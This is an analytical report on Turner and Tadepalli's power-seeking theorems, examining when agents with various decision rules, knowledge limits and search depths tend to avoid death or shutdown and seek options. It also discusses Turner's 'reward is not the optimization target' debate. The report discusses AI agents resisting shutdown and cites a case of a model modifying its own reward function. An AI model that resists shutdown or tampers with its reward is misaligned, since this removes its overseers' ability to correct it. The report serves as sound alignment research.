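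When options involve chance, having more of them isn't enough to guarantee the tendency. Suppose Pac-Man can either die or pick one of two gambles. One gives the cherry with probability 70 per cent and the apple with probability 30 per cent, and the other reverses these odds. He still has two ways to survive and one way to die, but no relabelling turns certain death into a gamble between two fruits. If the utilities of the cherry, the apple and death are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, death is the best option when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 9, because the better gamble is then worth only $0.7\times10=7$. A maximiser therefore dies in four of the six permutations.

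### The rules that the result covers

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, the $n$-to-one tendency holds for agents that choose in any of these ways:

- **Optimal choice.** The agent picks an option with the highest expected utility. A version that breaks ties at random is also covered.
- **Anti-optimal choice.** The agent picks an option with the lowest expected utility.
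- **Boltzmann rationality.** The agent picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is its expected utility and $T>0$ is the temperature. Better options are more likely, and a higher temperature makes the agent less selective.
- **Best of $k$.** The agent draws $k$ options at random, each option being equally likely on every draw, and takes the best one it has drawn.
- **Satisficing.** The agent picks at random among the options whose expected utility is at least some threshold $t$. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to describe people who settle for what is good enough.
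- **Quantilizing with a uniform base distribution.** The agent ranks all options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$, treating every option as equally likely beforehand. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers.

The anti-optimal agent chooses the worst outcome by its own utility function, yet it survives for most utility functions. This is because minimising $u$ is the same as maximising $-u$, and rearranging $u$ rearranges $-u$ in the same way. The agent survives in two of the three possible outcomes, so the worst outcome is usually one of those two.

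One theorem covers nearly every rule on the list. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule EU-determined if its choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities, not on what the options are named. The theorem applies to all such rules, including clearly irrational ones. For example, an agent that picks the outcome with utility closest to 7 will also tend to survive, as will an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or to choose Boltzmann-rationally.

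The proof relies on a symmetry. Suppose someone relabels the options and rearranges the utilities to match. If the agent was likely to choose death because death was worth 10, it is now equally likely to choose the cherry because the cherry is worth 10. For an EU-determined rule and any swap $\phi$ that leaves the full set of options unchanged, this means

$$p(A\mid u)=p(\phi\cdot A\mid\phi\cdot u).$$

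Now take a utility function $u$ for which the agent favours $A$, and let $\phi_i$ be the swap that produces the $i$th copy of $A$ inside $B$. Then

$$p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot u)\;\geq\;p(\phi_i\cdot A\mid\phi_i\cdot u)\;=\;p(A\mid u)\;>\;p(B\mid u)\;\geq\;p(\phi_i\cdot A\mid u)\;=\;p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot u).$$

Both weak inequalities hold because the copy is part of $B$, and an agent can't be more likely to pick from a part than from the whole. The equalities follow from the symmetry, since doing a swap twice changes nothing. The strict inequality is the assumption that the agent favours $A$. Together, these steps show that the agent favours $B$ when its utility function is $\phi_i\cdot u$.

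It remains to show that different swaps never lead to the same function. If they did in the Pac-Man case, some function $u$ would come both from $u'$ by swapping death with the cherry and from $u''$ by swapping death with the apple, where the agent favours death under both $u'$ and $u''$. By the symmetry, the apple is as likely under $u$ as death is under $u''$. The apple is also equally likely under $u$ and $u'$, because the swap that links them doesn't involve it. But under $u'$ death is more likely than both fruits together, so it is more likely than the apple. Death is therefore more likely under $u'$ than under $u''$. The same argument with the fruits exchanged shows the reverse, which is a contradiction.

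### Six rules in the three-outcome example

The table below gives the probability that Pac-Man survives when the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six permutations, because the remaining two utilities can be assigned to the fruits in either order. Turner and Tadepalli print the values for the first four rules, and the last two rows follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
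|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, $T=1$ | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficing, $t=3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best of 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Quantilizing, $q=0.5$, uniform base | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |

The Boltzmann agent is almost a maximiser at this temperature. If death is worth 10, death has weight $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$, against $e^5\approx148$ for the better fruit and 1 for the worse, so the agent dies 99.3 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature brings these weights closer together, and above about 10.4 the two fruits together outweigh death even when death is worth 10. Survival is then more likely than death in all six permutations. A less selective agent can therefore show the tendency in more members of an orbit than a maximiser.

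The printed caption is wrong about the satisficer. According to the caption, survival is strictly more likely than death in two thirds of the permutations under each rule that Turner and Tadepalli tabulate. That is true of the optimal, anti-optimal and Boltzmann agents. But in the satisficer's printed rows, survival is strictly more likely in only two of the six permutations, those in which death is worth 0 and so falls below the threshold. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, and the agent picks each with probability one half.

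The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which requires at least twice as many permutations to favour survival as favour death. Here two favour survival and none favour death. Still, the example shows how little the theorem can guarantee. At a threshold of 7, the satisficer behaves exactly like the maximiser, with four permutations favouring survival and two favouring death. At a threshold of 0, every outcome is good enough, so survival is more likely in all six permutations. At a threshold of 11, no outcome is good enough, so the formula assigns probability 0 to every outcome. All six permutations are then ties, and the theorem still holds.

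Each row of the table also adds up to 2, so every rule has the same average survival probability, 2/3. Any EU-determined rule that always picks something has this average, because each of the three outcomes takes each utility equally often over the orbit. The outcomes therefore receive equal shares of the total probability, and two of the three are ways to survive. An agent that ignored its utility function and picked an outcome at random would have the same average.

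The rules differ only in how they distribute that average over the possible goals. This difference doesn't matter to someone who knows nothing about the goal and considers every permutation equally likely, which is the case where Turner and Tadepalli's view is strongest. It matters a great deal to someone who knows that the agent's utility function assigns death a value of 0, because the maximiser will then certainly survive and the anti-optimal agent will certainly die.

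### "For most goals" is not a ranking

It is tempting to read "most goals favour $B$ over $A$" as a kind of preference and to combine such statements. If most goals favour $X$ over $Y$ and most favour $Y$ over $Z$, it seems that most should favour $X$ over $Z$. A reader of the paper showed in an online discussion that this can fail. The reader's example has three options and three settings of a parameter, which together form one orbit. It used the scores 1, 2 and 3, and dividing them by 6 turns them into choice probabilities:

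| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $Y$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| $Z$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Settings 2 and 3 make $X$ more likely than $Y$, settings 1 and 3 make $Y$ more likely than $Z$, and settings 1 and 2 make $Z$ more likely than $X$. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, which can also happen in majority voting when voters rank three candidates differently.

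Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of the chain. If $X$ is more likely than $Y$ for most members of every orbit, the conclusion still holds after replacing $X$ with something at least as likely as $X$ for every parameter, or $Y$ with something no more likely than $Y$ for every parameter. The cycle doesn't contradict their theorems, which compare two sets at a time, but it means that one can't chain pairwise results to work out which of many options an agent will tend to choose.

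The reader proposed adding up each option's probability over the orbit and ranking the options by their totals, instead of counting members. Totals are ordinary numbers, so this ranking can't form a cycle. In the example, each option has a total of 1, so all three tie. The theorem would then need a stronger form of retargetability. If the agent is more likely to choose $A$ than $B$ by some margin, the rearranged parameter must make $B$ more likely than $A$ by at least that margin.

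A reply in the discussion welcomed the suggestion, agreed with the parts its writer could check in about ten minutes, and encouraged the reader to develop the idea into a full post. The reader later published *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an essay that uses totals of this kind and examines when agents with different goals prefer to keep the same information about their environment. The reader also reported that the original relation does not form cycles for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. The function that indicates whether an option is optimal takes only these values, so the problem mainly concerns the rules that the newer theorem added, such as Boltzmann rationality.

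Comparing totals avoids the cycles but loses some information. In the table of rules, a satisficer and a maximiser have the same totals even though they behave quite differently under most of the six utility functions.

### Agents that favour some options from the start

The symmetry in the proof fails if the agent treats options differently for reasons unrelated to their expected utility. The extreme case is an agent that always chooses death. Rearranging its utility function has no effect, so it dies under all six permutations. An agent that always chose the cherry would survive under all six. Unequal treatment can therefore strengthen or destroy the tendency, depending on which options it favours.

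Quantilizers are more revealing because both a prior habit and a goal influence their choices. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. The following calculation, which is original to this report, applies their formula to a base distribution that is far from uniform. Suppose that before his goal has any influence, Pac-Man would choose death with probability 90 per cent and each fruit with probability 5 per cent.

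Let $q=0.5$, so that he samples from the better half of this distribution. If death is worth 5 and one fruit is worth 10, that fruit fills 5 percentage points of the top half and death fills the other 45, so he survives with probability $0.05/0.5$, or 10 per cent. If death is worth 0, the two fruits fill 10 of the 50 points and he survives with probability 20 per cent. If death is worth 10, it fills the whole top half and he never survives. Death is more likely than survival under all six permutations.

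| $q$ | Survival, death worth 10 | Survival, death worth 5 | Survival, death worth 0 | Permutations for survival / tied / for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 / 0 / 2 |

A smaller $q$ makes the agent more selective and gives the goal more influence. At $q=0.1$ the permutations split evenly. At $q=0.05$ the best fruit fills the whole sample whenever it ranks above death, and the agent behaves like a maximiser.

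In this example the two-to-one tendency appears once $q$ is smaller than the probability of survival under the base distribution. This is because, when death is worth 5, the better fruit must fill more than half of the sample, and it has half of the base probability of survival. If habit led Pac-Man to a fruit only one time in a million, he would have to sample from less than the top millionth of his options for the tendency to return. So the theorem's conclusion can hold for an agent with strong habits, but only if its goal is strong enough to overcome them. Whether it is depends on the agent's selectivity and its base probability of survival, which the theorem doesn't specify.

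Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result for quantilizers also holds for non-uniform base distributions in which every option in $B$ is at least as likely as every option in $A$. In the example, each fruit has a base probability of 5 per cent and death has a base probability of 90 per cent, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

If there is only one way to die and no two options have equal utility, the swapping argument supports the conjecture. Suppose the agent is more likely to die than to survive. If we exchange the utilities of death and some fruit, the fruit takes death's old place in the ranking. The fruit has at least as much base probability as death had, and the options ranked above it have no more base probability than before, so the agent picks the fruit at least as often as it used to pick death, which is more than half the time. Two different fruits can't both be chosen more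 than half the time, so exchanges with different fruits lead to different utility functions, and the counting proof applies. The conjecture is broader than this case, since it also allows several ways to die and options with equal utility.

### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

All the rules in the table pick an outcome, and the calculation assumes the agent then reaches it. This assumption matters most for the random agent. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Suppose Pac-Man must make ten correct turns to reach a fruit, choosing between two directions each time, and any mistake leads to a ghost. He survives two times in three if he picks one of the three outcomes at random and knows how to reach it, but only about once in a thousand games if he picks each turn at random.

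Retargetability can even produce the opposite tendency if it applies to moves rather than outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli describe a player with five possible moves, only one of which avoids immediate death. If the player picks the move with the highest reward, most ways of assigning rewards to moves lead it to pick one of the four fatal ones. If it instead picks the final screen of the game with the highest reward, most reward functions lead it to make the safe move, because nearly all of those screens are available only to a player who is still alive. The theorem covers both players but gives different conclusions, because the larger set contains fatal moves for the first player and futures in which the player survives for the second.

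Turner and Tadepalli think an agent is less worrying, and less useful, if it is retargetable only over its actions and not over final outcomes. So to apply their theorem to a real agent, one has to know which of its choices respond to its goal. If the agent chooses among outcomes, one also has to know which outcomes it can find and how reliably it can reach them.

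## The view that the agent's knowledge and search must be modelled

The power-seeking theorems apply their counting argument to the options available in the environment. A bounded agent chooses from a shorter list, because it can only pick options that it has discovered and knows how to carry out. Most goals may favour a different choice from this shorter list, so a model that omits the agent's knowledge and search could be wrong about that choice, as well as about how reliably the agent picks the best option.

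Turner and colleagues acknowledged the problem in an appendix, using the example of a lottery. One available policy has you buy the winning ticket, which is excellent for any goal that money can help with. POWER averages the value of the best policies, so it is calculated as if you could win, even though it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

### POWER relative to the policies an agent knows

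The appendix represents a bounded agent by a function called pol. For each goal and discount rate, pol gives the policy that the agent would follow, which is roughly the best one it has learned so far. Turner's co-authors and he then average what the agent would achieve with it:

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{R\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\\ s'\sim T(s,a)}}\left[\lim_{\gamma^{*}\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^{*})\,V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^{*})\right].$$

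The calculation starts by drawing a goal $R$. The agent takes the action $a$ that its policy recommends in state $s$, and the transition probabilities $T$ determine the next state $s'$. The calculation then records the average reward per step from $s'$ on. The limit matters only at $\gamma=1$, where an undiscounted total could be infinite. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the formula gives ordinary POWER. Under the new measure, a person facing a dozen soldiers has hardly any power, because no policy she knows begins with the right muscle movements.

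In the appendix's example, the agent starts in a state with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, another leads to state 4, and the rest lead to state 5.

An agent that tries actions at random in a simulator soon finds states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find states 3 and 4. Even a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would total fewer than $10^{27}$, a tiny fraction of the number of actions.

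The table shows what happens as a farsighted agent ($\gamma=1$) learns more. Turner and colleagues describe the agents in every row except the third, for a general distribution of rewards. The fractions are for the case where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Chance of going left |
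|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the routes to states 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Everything except the route to state 4 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

The agent that doesn't know about two of the routes sees two final states on the left and one on the right. It gains power by going left, and left is the better choice for two thirds of the reward functions. The optimal agent has three final states on the right, so it gains power by going right, and right is the better choice for most reward functions. A researcher who used the ordinary theorems to predict the less informed agent's choice would therefore get the direction wrong.

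Treating that agent as intermediate between a random agent and an optimal one would not help either. The random agent goes left half the time and the optimal agent two fifths of the time, but the agent that lacks two routes goes left two thirds of the time, which is outside that range. As it learns, its chance of going left first rises and then falls.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem about retargetable rules, but researchers have to apply the theorem to the agent's list of options. If that list is states 1, 2 and 5, the left side contains two copies of the right side, and the theorem correctly predicts a tendency to go left.

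The agent's ignorance matters less for predicting whether it will avoid shutdown. Suppose it knows how to be shut down and how to reach $m$ final states that require staying on. With the same uniform rewards, a maximiser avoids shutdown with probability $m/(m+1)$, which is 90 per cent if it knows nine such states, 67 per cent if it knows two and 50 per cent if it knows one. Missing knowledge weakens the tendency but doesn't reverse it, because shutdown is only one outcome. This supports Turner's reply to Ngo that avoiding shutdown is a safer prediction than some convoluted route to power. But if $m=0$, the agent knows no way to stay on and will be shut down whatever it wants.

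When an agent chooses between two ways of staying on, such as seizing a resource or leaving it alone, the prediction depends much more on what the agent has discovered.

Under this measure, a bounded agent can gain power either by moving to a state where the policies it knows achieve more or by learning better policies. In the table, learning raises POWER at the start from 3/4 to 5/6 without the agent moving. However, the formula cannot represent an agent that expects to learn, because Turner and his co-authors let pol return only policies under which the agent chooses in the same way every time it visits a state. An agent that goes right to search for hidden routes, and then uses what it finds, has to act differently on a later visit. To represent it, a modeller would have to make the agent's knowledge part of the state.

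Another difficulty is that pol does not separate what the agent knows from how it decides. An agent that knows every route but picks actions at random has the same pol, and therefore the same POWER, as an agent that knows nothing. The two agents would respond very differently to a lesson on how to reach state 3.

### Searching among outcomes and searching among plans

An agent may know how to do many things yet consider only a few of them before it acts. The best-of-$k$ rule is a simple model of this, in which a larger $k$ means more search.

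In the Pac-Man example, each of the three outcomes is equally likely on every draw. If death has the highest utility, he dies if he draws it at least once, with probability $1-(2/3)^k$. If death ranks second, he dies if he draws it and never draws the best fruit, with probability $(2/3)^k-(1/3)^k$. If death ranks last, he dies only if every draw is death, with probability $(1/3)^k$.

| Outcomes considered, $k$ | Dies, death ranked first | Dies, death ranked second | Dies, death ranked last | Average |
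|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.002% | 33.3% |

The three expressions always add up to 1, so over the whole orbit he survives two times in three for every $k$. At $k=1$ he isn't searching, and survival is more likely than death under all six utility functions, but from $k=2$ onwards it is more likely under only four. Someone who counted the survivors among many such agents with different goals couldn't tell from the count whether the agents were clever or were choosing outcomes at random.

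Ability still matters, since an agent that can pick an outcome at random and then bring it about is already quite capable. We can see how much this ability contributes by having Pac-Man draw plans instead of outcomes. In the earlier maze, a plan is a sequence of ten turns, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences gets past the ghosts. Suppose that the safe route is equally likely to end next to the cherry or the apple, and that he can foresee which when he considers the plan. If each draw is independent, a random plan leads to death with probability 1,023/1,024 and to each fruit with probability 1/2,048.

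| Plans considered, $k$ | Survives, death ranked first | Survives, death ranked second | Survives, death ranked last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 38.6% | 62.4% | 33.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 66.4% |

With fewer than 710 plans, death is more likely than survival under all six utility functions. With 710 to 1,419 plans, survival is more likely only when death ranks last, as it does under two of the six. The two-to-one tendency appears at 1,420 plans. The theorem for best-of-$k$ doesn't cover this agent, because it assumes that every outcome is equally likely on each draw.

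Search effort has no effect on the average in the first table but accounts for almost all the difference in the second, although the rule for choosing among the draws is the same. The tables differ in how hard it is to find a way of surviving. A model must therefore specify what the agent searches through as well as how long it searches.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Agents also differ in how far into the future they look. In an MDP, the discount rate offers one way to represent this. In the Pac-Man example with a junction, the optimality probability of going right rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1, and we can work out what happens in between. Let $D$, $J$ and $M$ be the rewards of death, the junction and the better fruit. Going right is optimal when $D<(1-\gamma)J+\gamma M$. Since $D$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average of the right-hand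 side:

$$\Pr(\text{right is optimal})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

An agent that doesn't discount but can plan only $d$ steps ahead compares $dD$ with $J+(d-1)M$. The same calculation gives a probability of $2/3-1/(6d)$ that it goes right. A discounting agent with $\gamma=1-1/d$ would make the same choice. For example, an agent that plans ten steps ahead and one that discounts with $\gamma=0.9$ both go right for 65 per cent of reward functions.

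These two agents behave alike here, but a faster computer would affect them differently. Discounting is part of what the first agent wants, so the extra speed gives it no reason to care more about the future. The second agent can use the speed to look further ahead, which increases its tendency to go right.

Beal and Smith (1994) tested the effect of planning depth in computer chess. A conventional chess program tries every sequence of moves up to a certain depth, scores each final position, and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move. The scores normally reflect chess knowledge, such as the value of the pieces, but Beal and Smith used random numbers instead. With a search one move deep, the program played at random, but its play became much stronger as the search got deeper.

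The usual explanation is that random scores make a program favour positions where it has many moves and its opponent has few. Suppose one move leaves the opponent 10 possible replies and another leaves 30. The opponent will choose the reply with the worst score for the program. Three times in four, the lowest of the 40 random scores is among the 30 replies, so the program chooses the move that leaves 10. If the program looks one step further, it also favours positions that give it many moves, because the highest of many random scores tends to be high. Chess players call the number of available moves mobility, and having more of it usually helps a player. Levene and Fenner study this connection mathematically in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*.

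A simpler explanation for some of the improvement might be that a program that looks ahead can see checkmates coming. Isenberg, in *random evaluation perturbation factor*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, mentions a precaution against giving lookahead this advantage. He also reports that a program that randomly scores the positions at the end of its search beats one that picks its moves at random, by a margin that grows with search depth.

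Having options also helped a program that had a real goal. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal and Smith tested a program that counted the pieces and added a random number worth less than a pawn. When the program searched five moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, adding the random number brought a gain of 63 per cent over a version without it. The gain was 97 per cent when the program followed captures to the end before counting the pieces.

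Without an opponent, the effect of depth is simpler. Suppose Pac-Man gives a random value to each position he could be in after exactly $d$ steps and heads for the best. His chance of choosing a direction is the share of those positions that lie in that direction. If going left kills him, there is one position on the left at every depth. If the path on the right splits in two at every step after the first, there are $2^{d-1}$ positions on the right. He goes right with probability 1/2 at depth 1, 2/3 at depth 2 and 16/17 at depth 5.

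Depth therefore has an effect, unlike the number of draws in the first best-of-$k$ table, because searching deeper adds outcomes to the list. But the search has to be deep enough to reach the options. If the path on the right is a plain corridor for ten steps and splits only after that, a planner that looks ten steps ahead still goes right only half the time.

The chess experiments also separate planning depth from knowledge, since every version of the program has the complete rules built in. A trained system usually also has to learn the rules of its environment.

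### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli examine a case where learning is the obstacle. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room that contains a key and needs the key to get out. The game's swords, torches and amulets are in other rooms. Points are rare, so a learner gets little feedback. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function and produces an agent, as the decision rule. They ask whether that agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps.

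The proofs cover agents that find the best final screen exactly. Most of the screens such an agent could be seeing at step 1,000 are beyond the first room, so the theorem about copies implies a strong tendency to leave. Counting screens may understate this tendency, because an agent could leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving.

Another of their proofs concerns rewards that add up the items the agent holds at the end, with a fixed weight for each kind of item. The first room contains only a key, and three other kinds of item lie outside. Exact maximisers again tend to leave the room, by at least three to one.

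No real system works like these maximisers. With five actions and 1,000 steps, there are about $10^{699}$ possible action sequences. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider learning algorithms, but they give only arguments about them, not proofs.

The weakest is the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games. Another research team had reported that DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never got the key and so never left the room. If so, changing the weights of the items can't change what it learns, because it never encounters a reward for any item. Their analysis excludes the case where all four weights are zero, since swapping zeros does nothing and an agent trained without reward tends to stay where it is. For DQN, every set of weights is in effect all zeros, so the reason it lacks the tendency to leave has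 nothing to do with which goals are common.

They then imagine an algorithm that can explore the first room and three more, where it can get a sword as well as a key. They consider only positive, unequal weights and argue that the agent stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword. If these two weights are swapped, the agent leaves to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable.

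The argument is informal, and it does not account for one option in the paper's own list of what this agent can collect, which is a sword and a key together. With positive weights, both items are always worth more than the key alone, so an agent that found its best option would leave under every such set of weights. The swap is needed only if the agent can bring back one item but not both. The conclusion that such an agent tends to leave still holds, and for a perfect maximiser with these options the reason is simpler.

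Their last example is Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game by remembering the places it had reached and returning to them before exploring further. They say it is "probably" good enough at exploring to be even more retargetable, but they don't test it with different item weights. They also speculate that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable, because they are often impressive for being able to produce a different kind of outcome when someone changes the reward.

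This may explain how power-seeking could appear as systems improve. No reward function leads a system to the options beyond some obstacle until the system can find them, and then most reward functions may. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. But we can't tell from one video game how smoothly the change would happen elsewhere. It also may not always go in one direction. In the left/right example, an agent that learned one extra route on the right became less likely to go left.

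### Bounded optimality

Each of these models has a particular limit specified by hand, such as an undiscovered route or a number of draws. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose a general way to specify limits. They argue that perfect rationality is an unsuitable standard for AI because it demands things no machine can do. They ask instead for the best program that a given machine can run.

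Let $M$ be the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that fit on it. When a program $l$ runs on $M$, it turns each history of observations into an action, and $\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)$ stands for the resulting behaviour. If $V$ is the expected utility of that behaviour in environment $E$ under utility function $U$, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}\in\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),E,U).$$

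The definition maximises over programs rather than actions. A program that always finds the best move but takes an hour will lose to a cruder one if the ghost arrives in a second. The definition accounts for computation time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

This can change a power-seeking prediction. Suppose Pac-Man's machine can't distinguish a cherry from an apple. It can run a program that goes left and dies, or one that goes right and takes the nearer fruit, which is equally likely to be either kind. If death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, going right has an expected utility of 7.5 when death is worth 0, 5 when death is worth 5, and 2.5 when death is worth 10. Going right is therefore best under two of the six possible utility functions, going left is best under two, and the other two are ties. With independent uniform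 rewards, going right is best half the time, compared with two thirds for a player who can tell the fruits apart. The second way to survive adds no value for the machine because it can't choose between the fruits.

To use the definition, a researcher needs to know the machine, the set of programs it can run, the environment and the utility function. Even then, finding the best program may be extremely hard. Russell and Subramanian find it for a simple class of machines that work under time limits, and use an automated mail sorter as their example. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number $k$ and in all sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine $k$ times faster as the best program does on the original machine.

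Neither standard describes what developers normally end up with. Training finds a program that works fairly well, but not necessarily the best one the hardware could run. Unlike unlimited optimality, bounded optimality excludes feats that no program on the machine could perform, but it may still overestimate a real agent. The weaker standard also compares programs only by the value they achieve, so two programs that meet it can differ on whether to accept shutdown when accepting and refusing have similar value.

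### Paying for information

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs*, describe limits without describing a machine. Their agent starts with a base distribution $p_0$ over options. It can move to a different distribution $p$, but it pays for how far it moves. It chooses $p$ to maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

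The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much information it takes to turn $p_0$ into $p$, and $1/\beta$ is the price of information. The best choice is

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}.$$

The agent is nearly a maximiser when the penalty on using information is very small, and stays close to its base distribution $p_0$ when the penalty is very large. If all options are equally likely under $p_0$, the formula is the same as Boltzmann rationality with temperature $1/\beta$, so the information penalty might explain why a bounded agent would choose that way.

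In this model, picking an option with certainty requires $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits. If the base distribution in the left/right example is given by the agent acting at random, state 5 has probability 1/2 and requires one bit, while states 1 and 2 require two bits each. States 3 and 4 require about 33 billion bits each, because a randomly acting agent has almost no chance of reaching them.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent facing an extremely large penalty for using information goes left half the time. With a moderately small penalty, it chooses the best of states 1, 2 and 5 for nearly every reward function, and so goes left two thirds of the time. It finds states 3 and 4 worth considering only if $\beta$ is above roughly 23 billion. As $\beta$ grows far beyond that, its chance of going left falls to two fifths. Changing $\beta$ alone thus reproduces the rise and fall that came from learning,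 although here the agent doesn't learn anything and the penalty for using information just gets smaller.

The model needs a utility function, a base distribution and a penalty for departing from that distribution. Its predictions depend heavily on the base distribution. An option with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever the size of the penalty, so the model can also represent options the agent will never think of.

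The number of bits needed to specify a plan may also be a poor measure of how hard the plan is to find. If all sequences of ten turns are equally likely at first, "always turn right" takes ten bits, and so does the most irregular route through the maze, though a short program could produce the first much more easily. Bounded optimality can account for that difference, but only if researchers can describe the machine and its programs in detail. For a trained neural network, they usually can't supply that description or a base distribution in advance, so they would have to estimate the agent's limits from its behaviour.

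## The view that training, not rational choice, should be modelled

Every model so far describes how well an agent pursues a given goal. Assuming a goal needs justification when the agent is a neural network, because nobody writes one into it. Developers choose an architecture, data and a reward function, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until it behaves well in training. Some researchers conclude that predictions should start from this process. They ask which behaviour training strengthened and how that behaviour will carry over to new situations, and they leave open whether the result resembles the pursuit of reward.

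### What reward does to a network

Turner made the case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He had in mind policy-gradient algorithms, which change a network's weights directly to make some actions more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, a network with weights $w$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_w(a\mid s)$. If a total reward of $G$ follows, the algorithm changes the weights by

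$$\Delta w=\eta\,G\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes this action more likely in this state, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so a large reward produces a large step and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone have it as a goal, and after training the network can act without receiving any reward.

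Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot was recognising rubbish and steering towards it, so training strengthens those habits. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would only train the robot to press buttons, which wouldn't serve its existing aims. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He didn't expect training to produce one by default.

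Turner argued that although training selects for high reward, it does not favour agents that want reward over agents that want something that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an agent that looks for red objects as much as one that looks for reward.

In September 2023 he limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't learn a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern for the opposing view that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target. Gwern considered the model-free class irrelevant. He thought that a system that plans with a model of the world, or a language model that has learned to imitate such planners from human text, will optimise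 reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough.

Turner conceded part of this in 2025. He had not appreciated in 2022 that language models already understand the idea of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training could therefore strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimiser, and cited an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

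The power-seeking theorems are less useful whether Turner or Gwern is right. If Turner is right, we cannot infer a trained network's goals from its reward function. If Gwern is right, we know that a sufficiently smart network seeks reward, so we could ask directly whether shutdown would reduce its reward, without counting over all possible goals.

### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal post about his early theorems. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

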